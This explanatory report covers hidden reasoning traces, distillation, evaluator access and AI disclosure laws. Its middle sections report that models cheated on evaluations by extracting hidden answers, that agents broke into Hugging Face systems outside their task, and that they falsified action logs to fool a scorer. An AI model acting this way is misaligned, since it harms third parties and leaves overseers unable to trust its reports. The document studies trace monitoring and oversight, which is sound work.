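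*Expanding External Access* proposes three levels of access, starting with black-box access and minimal information about the model. It suggests white-box access only at the highest level, when a model is much more capable than its predecessors, when the decision to release it depends on the results, or when privacy-preserving tools make such access practical. Shevlane's 2022 suggestion would require a company to disclose less than white-box access does, because the evaluator would send in a tool and receive only the results. The company could inspect the tool first and refuse any request that would expose the weights. The evaluator would have to trust that the company had run the tool on the right model, and she would have one fewer way to check because the probabilities are no longer available.

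## Why companies hid their models' written reasoning, 2024 to 2026

An evaluator who can't record a closed model's activations may still be able to read its reasoning trace. A trace is readable text, like documentation, but the model writes it while computing its answer. Competitors can also train their own models on traces. OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model in 2024, and Google and Anthropic later did much the same.

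### o1, R1 and the move to summaries

OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model in September 2024. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI published reasoning traces for several sample problems but said that users would see only a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of bad behaviour, but acknowledged that hiding them had disadvantages.

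In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. He was unhappy with the decision to hide the reasoning. Developers who used o1 through the API also paid for every token of hidden reasoning but, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* from Asimov's Addendum, did not get even the summary.

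In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and showed its full written reasoning before each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also explained the training method, which OpenAI had not done for o1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training software rewards the successful ones. An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME math exam. Its reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and the right format, and used no human examples of reasoning.

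Google and Anthropic also showed traces at first. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking returned them through its API in January 2025, and Anthropic displayed those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Both companies introduced summaries in May 2025. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the interfaces for Claude, GPT and Gemini all return summaries, and that Claude's are the most concise. Willison (2026) reports in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the three companies also send the trace itself to customers' software in encrypted form. Anyone who runs R1 on their own computers can still read its full traces.

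### How one model learns from another's traces

Distillation originally required access to the inside of the stronger model, known as the teacher. But Quanta Magazine points out that a weaker model, the student, can also learn a good deal from the teacher's answers to well-chosen questions. This takes four steps:

1. Collect questions, such as mathematics problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its traces and answers.
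3. Discard examples that are too easy or badly formatted.
4. Train the student to predict the saved text, one token at a time.

The training software measures the student's error on each example as

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first saved token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Training lowers this loss by making those tokens more likely.

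Suppose the question is 17 × 24. If the saved text is only "408", the student model can reduce its loss by memorising that number, which won't help it with 17 × 26. A trace might instead read "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". Each step is easier to predict from the one before, and splitting a number into tens and units works for other problems. The student also learns to write out such steps, which gives it more computation before it answers.

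As few as 1,000 traces can be enough to train a reasoning model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions with traces from Gemini Flash Thinking and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on these for 26 minutes using 16 chips. They could also make the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The table compares their model with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

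| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None added | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to reason for longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

On the AIME test, which has only 30 problems, s1 went from 8 correct answers to 15, and to 17 with longer reasoning. The Gemini teacher got 18. Only about 54% of the teacher's answers in the training set were correct, which suggests that the student was learning how to work through problems rather than memorizing answers. Muennighoff and colleagues think the original model had already learned to reason in its earlier training, and that the traces merely activated this ability. A weaker student would probably have gained less. The selection of examples also mattered, since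 training on 1,000 randomly chosen ones produced only 11 correct answers (36.7%).

DeepSeek released several distilled models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that the distilled models did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that the 32-billion-parameter version also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark in DeepSeek's tests. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think its reasoning traces would be valuable to rivals.

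### Complaints of copying

In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's reply became public that September with the peer-reviewed version of its paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text.

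Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the method could work without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check the denial.

The complaints became more specific in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, and that Anthropic accused Moonshot of trying to "extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces". In the same month, according to Just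 Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

DeepSeek's earlier denial concerned only R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't cover these allegations. Large-scale copying is fairly likely because three companies report the same thing, but all three compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect most of their evidence. Anthropic, for instance, identified Moonshot partly from request data that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic described distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies routinely apply to their own models. It objected to fake accounts and to breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

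### How well hiding works

All three American companies were already hiding full traces when they made the 2026 complaints, so hiding them had not ended the attempts to copy. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much protection hiding traces gives. They used R1 as the teacher because its real traces are available for comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on different parts of R1's output for 10,000 questions, then tested it on mathematics (MATH500) and on physics, chemistry and mathematics combined (JEEBench).

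| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| Reconstructed traces and answers | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's real traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training on answers alone, or on answers with summaries, made this student worse. Real traces raised its JEEBench score by 15 points but its MATH500 score by only one, perhaps because the student's developer had already optimised it for that test. The reconstructed traces came from another model, trained to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a summary. These raised the JEEBench score about half as much as the real ones. A second student, based on Meta's Llama, got worse at writing code even with the real traces, so traces are not always better training material.

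Zhang and colleagues then tried the same approach on GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces OpenAI hides, collecting 10,000 responses at a cost of $173.28. When a stronger model reconstructed the traces, the first student scored 76.0% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench. With R1's own traces, which anyone can obtain, it scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the same on JEEBench. Hiding the traces of a model roughly as good as R1 therefore protects very little, because a competitor can use R1's instead. It probably protects more when the model is much better than any open-weight one.

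Hiding traces still makes copying a model less convenient, but it looks like a weaker defence in 2026 than it did when OpenAI released o1. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that student models trained on expanded versions of the companies' summaries performed about as well as those trained on full traces, after both had gone through reinforcement learning.

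Companies could also show users a reworded trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a way to reword traces that keeps their information but makes them less useful for training student models of up to 32 billion parameters. The later results on summaries give reason to doubt that this protection would last once a student model is also trained with reinforcement learning. Reworded traces would at least give users more to read than summaries do, at a similar commercial risk.

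### What a summary leaves out

Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are typically about a quarter as long as its hidden traces. A summary may be enough for a user who wants to follow a calculation, but a safety evaluator wants to know whether the model considered cheating or suspected that it was being tested. If the summary mentions neither, she can't tell whether such thoughts were absent from the trace or just omitted from the summary.

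Undetected cheating can distort a test result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the raw traces of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested the model. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR also saw it reasoning about the evaluation environment.

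Traces can also help with the opposite problem, a model that deliberately does badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating and helping establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

The strongest example comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents had falsified the record of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands that differed from those the agent had run, although all the cases METR found were small tests. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning. In their reasoning traces, they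 wrote that they wanted to fool an automated scorer and knew the attack was outside their assigned task. A reader with only the record of actions would have had a partly false account and much less evidence of the motive.

OpenAI's case for monitoring raw traces depends on the traces being legible and faithfully reflecting how the model reached its answer, but a model can compute things it never writes down. A summary of the trace has the same weakness, and the summariser may also miss something.

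### The terms on which evaluators see raw traces

METR's published evaluations give the fullest picture of outside access. OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5's reasoning in 2025 but reviewed its report before publication. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some context about an interim report, and "some longer reasoning trace extracts". He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still could not see some of the evidence they needed to judge METR's interpretation for themselves.

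METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. The same terms applied to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

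In a pilot project in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the raw reasoning traces of their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the final report. Each could also withdraw without the public learning of it, until it approved the use of its information. The project shows that competing companies can let the same outsider read their traces, which makes it hard to argue that commercial secrecy rules this out.

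For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI said the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, but it could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work.

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from raw traces. According to a footnote in METR's account of this investigation, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty raw extracts "for IP reasons", so that version paraphrases some of the others and marks them with curly brackets. OpenAI therefore restricted what the public could read, but METR had already seen the originals. A September 2026 report, which appears to be based on this footnote, stated instead that OpenAI had paraphrased raw traces in a private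 report on intellectual-property grounds.

Distillation can't easily explain that limit. The s1 experiment used 1,000 complete traces, and a hundred short extracts about a hacking incident would make a very poor training set. A competitor might still have learned something by reading them, since most came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used that model. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But a paraphrase can change a sentence's tone, which matters when readers judge an agent's intentions.

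### Leaving traces unpolished

OpenAI's other argument for hiding o1's traces was about safety. It wanted to be able to monitor them for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. If it trained the model to write only acceptable thoughts, the model might learn to omit unacceptable ones and act on them anyway. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the traces to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want users to see what they might contain.

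R1 gives this argument some support. DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping each trace in one language, because people found such traces easier to read, although this slightly reduced its performance. This reward may have made R1 easier to monitor, since R1-Zero had sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek also scored the whole response, including the trace, for harmlessness, which is closer to what OpenAI feared.

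METR values OpenAI's practice of not training against reasoning traces. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating partly reassuring, because the cheating suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it said an ordinary evaluation before release could not rule this out.

A company that hides traces from users may still have trained on them. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded traces during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI assured METR that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been under no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, but METR did not independently verify this. Outsiders would need training records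 as well as raw traces to check such an assurance.

The safety argument is a reasonable one for keeping raw traces out of a consumer product. It is a much weaker reason to keep them from evaluators, who expect ugly material and have no use for a polished version. Publishing long extracts could create some of the same pressure to make traces presentable, but OpenAI did not cite that as its reason for allowing only thirty.

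## Disclosure laws and their exceptions for trade secrets, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI agreed to let METR read its raw reasoning traces but could limit what METR published. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose certain information. Most of these laws protect trade secrets in some way, but California's law on training data has no exception for them, and xAI has challenged it in court partly for that reason.

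| Law | What the developer must disclose | Who receives it | Protection for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Architecture, size, data, methods, compute, test results | Regulators, on request | Officials must keep them confidential |
| EU AI Act: information for customers | What the model can and can't do, and how to build on it | Firms that build products on the model | The developer may withhold them |
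| EU AI Act: training summary | Main sources of training content | The public | The official template asks for limited detail |
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of training data on 12 topics | The public | None |
| California's SB 53 | Plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model | The public | The developer may redact them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The public | The developer may redact them |

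### The EU's confidential documentation

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the number of parameters, the training methods, the origin and filtering of the data, and the compute and energy used. OpenAI left nearly all of this information out of its GPT-4 report.

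A developer can't use trade secrecy as a reason to refuse such a request. Article 78 requires officials and anyone working for them to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. As in *Kewanee*, the developer keeps its secret because the recipients must protect it, though an official could later take a job at a rival.

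The Act gives firms that build on a model a weaker right to information. If a company turns a language model into a hiring tool, for example, the model's developer must give it enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet its own legal duties. But the developer may protect its trade secrets, and in practice it is the first to decide what counts as one. Withholding information from a customer is easier to justify than withholding it from a regulator, since the customer may also develop competing models. It could still leave the maker of the hiring tool unable to find out why its product favours certain applicants.

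Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training content, which the weights alone don't reveal.

### The public summary

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the content used for training. Under Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act, the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It should cover the sources broadly, without technical detail, and take account of trade secrets.

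In July 2025 the Commission published a template that puts this compromise into practice. Developers give the size of their data only in very wide bands. They name large public datasets but can describe private datasets in general terms, unless those are already publicly known. For data collected from websites, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer.

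OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much a developer discloses under these rules. OpenAI ticked the highest band for all four types of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The next band down for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would cover both GPT-3's 300 billion and the 3.6 trillion reported for PaLM 2. Bands this wide would not let a competitor work out how a developer had divided its budget.

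OpenAI named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers have used for years. Asked whether it had signed licensing agreements with copyright holders, it ticked "Other" instead of "yes" or "no", and wrote that its broad partnerships "may include" access to material that is not public. Under domain names, it listed only categories, such as legal and government resources, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". A newspaper or an illustrator could not tell from this whether OpenAI had collected their work.

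The template asks for a list of domain names, so this answer appears to fall short. Google's argument about data poisoning gives some reason for caution, but the Commission already weighed such interests when it wrote the template. If the Commission accepts categories from OpenAI, other developers will have little reason to list domain names.

The summary does reveal that OpenAI used interactions with ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, as well as synthetic data written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also reveals that OpenAI collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before it released the model in the EU.

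The approach of enforcement seems to have affected when OpenAI finished its training summary for GPT-5.5. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. METR had tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, so OpenAI had probably released GPT-5.5 well before it finished the summary.

### Redaction in California and New York

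California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the results of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from using models internally.

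A developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The duty to explain redactions at least lets readers ask whether a commercial or security reason applies to each passage. Because the developer keeps the full text, an investigator could later compare it with the redacted version. But SB 53 does not provide for routine review of redactions. It also mainly requires summaries, and a developer can leave an awkward finding out of a summary without redacting anything. The law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk only partly limits such omissions.

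New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also let developers redact trade secrets from their safety plans, but they had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as they offered the model plus five years. It gave state officials a stronger right of access than California's SB 53 did, because the attorney general and the homeland security division could request the plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027.

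Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that SB 53's protections for trade secrets lower the risk that a company will sue the state for taking its property, though they may also make the law less informative. xAI's conduct supports the first point. On 29 December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, which has no such protections, and the next day it published a framework that it said complied with SB 53 (xAI, 2025).

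### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, whatever the size of the company, and reaches back to systems released since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The summary must cover 12 topics:

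- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information, or aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned or processed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
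- whether it used synthetic data

The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence. It contains no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

### The summaries that companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens", and OpenAI processes them with "a variety of techniques". The summary names no dataset, not even Common Crawl. The EU template therefore produced a more informative document than California's 12 topics.

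Some of OpenAI's dates are also puzzling. The company told Californians that it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, a year after it published GPT-3, though it may have meant only the systems that AB 2013 covers. It also said it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary gives March 2013 as the start of the period for crawled data, more than two years before OpenAI existed. The EU date may reflect pages that someone else collected, but a reader can't tell.

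Anthropic's summary is longer. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, considers it possibly the best of the three but doubts that it meets the law's minimum requirements. The summary gives the size of Anthropic's data as "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 15,000 billion, in 2024. Anthropic's phrase could be literally true of a dataset that size, but readers would learn very little about the dataset from it.

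Anthropic also refers readers to each model's system card to find the period in which it collected public data, but Johnston could not find that information in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that its datasets may include consumer information to the extent that the sources contain it, which Johnston points out is trivially true. He also notes that the company scanned printed books on a large scale, which the summary doesn't clearly mention.

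xAI's summary, according to Popular AI, lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI itself described it to the court as a "high-level, limited disclosure" that revealed no trade secrets.

Competitors and customers could learn almost nothing from these summaries. Other developers may take the same approach. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that many had apparently been waiting to see what the largest companies would post.

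### xAI's claim that California is taking its property

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The following month it asked the federal court in Los Angeles to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 while the case went ahead. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. If rivals learned which sources it used, they would go and acquire the ones they lacked. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the complaint predicted that OpenAI would almost certainly do this, and that xAI would do the same to OpenAI.

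This is a plausible account of how a list of sources could be valuable, but the motion's main example is much weaker. To show that some developers use less obvious legal data than others, it cites Justia, a free legal website, and the US Government Publishing Office. Anyone collecting legal text would know about both. xAI had a good case on the other part of the legal test, which is whether it took reasonable steps to keep its information secret. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for as long as a project requires.

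The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and xAI argued that forcing it to publish its trade secrets would do this in two ways. One is a per se taking, in which the government appropriates property outright, as when it builds a road across someone's land. xAI reasoned that a trade secret consists entirely of the right to exclude others, so forced publication appropriates all of it. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) writes that he knows of nobody who has won a trade secret case on this theory. He also thinks the theory fits awkwardly, because publication destroys a secret without giving the state possession of it.

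xAI's alternative was a regulatory taking, in which a rule interferes so severely with property that the government must pay. Courts weigh the economic harm, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner had reasonable, investment-backed expectations that the law would protect the property.

Both sides can cite *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* on whether xAI could expect confidentiality, because Monsanto had a claim only for data it submitted while a statute promised confidentiality. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced in January 2024, so it can argue that it gathered its early data under a similar promise. But it released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, months after Newsom signed the bill. Its case is therefore much stronger for Grok 1 and Grok 2, and for any data it collected before then for later models.

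Hattingh adds that California never promised to protect summaries of AI training data, which were a new kind of information. The state can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business there. He accepts that this argument is weaker for systems already released, since a company can't go back and decide not to sell them.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision by a federal appeals court in Boston, is the more helpful precedent for xAI. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each cigarette brand, in order of quantity, so that the state could publish them. The court ruled that this would be an unconstitutional taking. According to the lead opinion, a state that destroys valuable trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect". xAI argued that California could not show even that, because consumers judge a model by how well it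 performs and only competitors would understand the data.

The tobacco case shows that a court may protect a recipe even when the product is deadly, which counts strongly against the view that public interest always prevails. But the Massachusetts law required a ranked list of ingredients for each brand, which reveals far more than a statement that a model was trained on public web pages. AB 2013 would be closer to that law if it required developers to disclose every source and its exact size. The decision also doesn't bind California courts.

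xAI's claim that consumers can't use the information is unconvincing. Hattingh points out that the dates show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and that details of the data help researchers judge how far to trust test scores, which xAI recommends to consumers instead. Hattingh does concede that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the public interest.

### Free speech and vagueness

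xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California replied that the summaries are commercial speech, like facts on a product label. Courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules, and a state then needs only a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary.

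The company argued that the exemptions for aircraft and defence showed that California was favouring certain viewpoints. That seems far-fetched, since a military system and a chatbot don't express opposing opinions just because they have different uses. Its point about the law's breadth is better, because AB 2013 covers even models that people have largely stopped using, and a summary for those models can do little to help anyone choose a product.

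xAI's last claim was that the law is too vague to obey. It does not define "dataset", and xAI said it could not know whether a high-level summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages.

### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his reasoning in full. He first ruled that xAI could bring the case, because the state had not promised to accept the company's limited summary and the threat of enforcement was therefore real enough.

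xAI's trade secret claim failed for lack of detail. Bernal accepted that datasets, and facts about them, could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. Its complaint acknowledged that many companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that xAI's datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its methods for cleaning them were distinctive.

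This was a fair demand because the legal test depends on what rivals don't already know. xAI did not have to reveal its data publicly to meet the demand, because courts routinely let companies file confidential evidence under seal.

xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought it strained credulity to claim that no consumer could use information about training data. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote his conclusion that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, which was not enough for an injunction. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

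Bernal's ruling did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional, whether any particular fact about xAI's data is a trade secret, or how detailed a summary must be. xAI could return with specific evidence, but its argument might be harder to make because OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without complaining that they lost any secrets. Sokhansanj expects that if California accepts those summaries, xAI will have to show why its own would need to reveal more.

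xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his court. In its September reply brief, according to Popular AI, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California maintained that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November 2026, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. They had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply with the law in the meantime.

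The free speech claim could have wider effects than the property claim. An exception for trade secrets protects a state against the argument that it is taking property, but a company can object to compelled speech even when the speech contains no secrets. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's theory, if judges accepted it, would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well as ordinary financial and environmental disclosures. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief opposing xAI, which urges a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate facts about commercial products.

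AB 2013 does not provide for a case-by-case review like the one European judges required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so a company that believes full disclosure would reveal a trade secret can only write a vague summary or sue.

### Inspecting training data under a protective order

xAI cited a September 2024 order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in San Francisco, to support its claim that training data are secret. The order is at least as useful for showing how to examine secret data without publishing them.

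Lawyers in an American civil case can demand relevant evidence from the other side. If the evidence contains a trade secret, the judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see it and what they may do with it. In *Tremblay*, authors including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman accused OpenAI of training its models on their books. Their lawyers and experts could examine the training data at OpenAI's offices on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to agree to confidentiality, leave recording devices outside, and follow restrictions on note-taking.

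The authors could therefore search the data for their books, which neither OpenAI's California summary nor its EU summary would show. OpenAI kept control of the files, and the court could punish anyone who leaked what they had seen. Like the criminal defendants Wexler wrote about, the authors were not business rivals. Judges often approve such terms because both sides accept them, so the order doesn't prove that every fact about OpenAI's data is a trade secret.

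A practical weakness of this arrangement is that inspectors depend on the company to keep its machines running properly. In a separate case in New York, lawyers and experts for The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's data on virtual machines that the company had set up. In November 2024 they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers had to repeat much of their work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI denied destroying evidence and blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested.

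Inspection also can't recover data that a developer no longer has. In 2024, court filings in another lawsuit brought by authors revealed that OpenAI had deleted the two book collections it used for GPT-3. OpenAI said it deleted them in 2022 because it had stopped using them in 2021. SB 53's rule about keeping unredacted documents would not have prevented the deletion, because it covers a developer's published safety documents, not its training data.

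Protective orders are a good template for auditors' access in most respects. They let outside experts with a strong reason to find problems examine the original material, while a judge settles disputes about access. But someone has to file a lawsuit first, and the judge will normally allow access only to evidence relevant to it. If the parties settle, the public may never learn what the experts found. A regulator could use a similar secured room without waiting for a copyright claim, and could publish its conclusions without the trade secrets.

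### Which laws reach weights and activations

AB 2013 does not require a developer to disclose weights, as both Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) point out. SB 53 mentions weights mainly as something to protect, and requires a large developer's framework to explain how it secures unreleased weights against theft. A regulator could receive every document that these California laws require and still have no right to test the model's internals. The RAISE Act likewise relies on documents and incident reports.

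American court rules go further in principle, because they let a party inspect, test or sample the other side's electronically stored information, and a model's weights are a computer file. An author who wanted to show that a model had memorised her book might ask to test its weights under a protective order. She would have to convince the judge that ordinary queries were not enough and that the tests justified their cost.

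Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power to investigate systemic risks, or when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78's confidentiality rules apply to whatever the evaluators see.

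Article 92 mentions source code but not weights or activations. Source code alone would not help an evaluator much, because the program that runs a language model can be quite short and doesn't include the weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to let an evaluator record activations on the developer's own servers, since the article would add little if it covered only the API that every customer can use.

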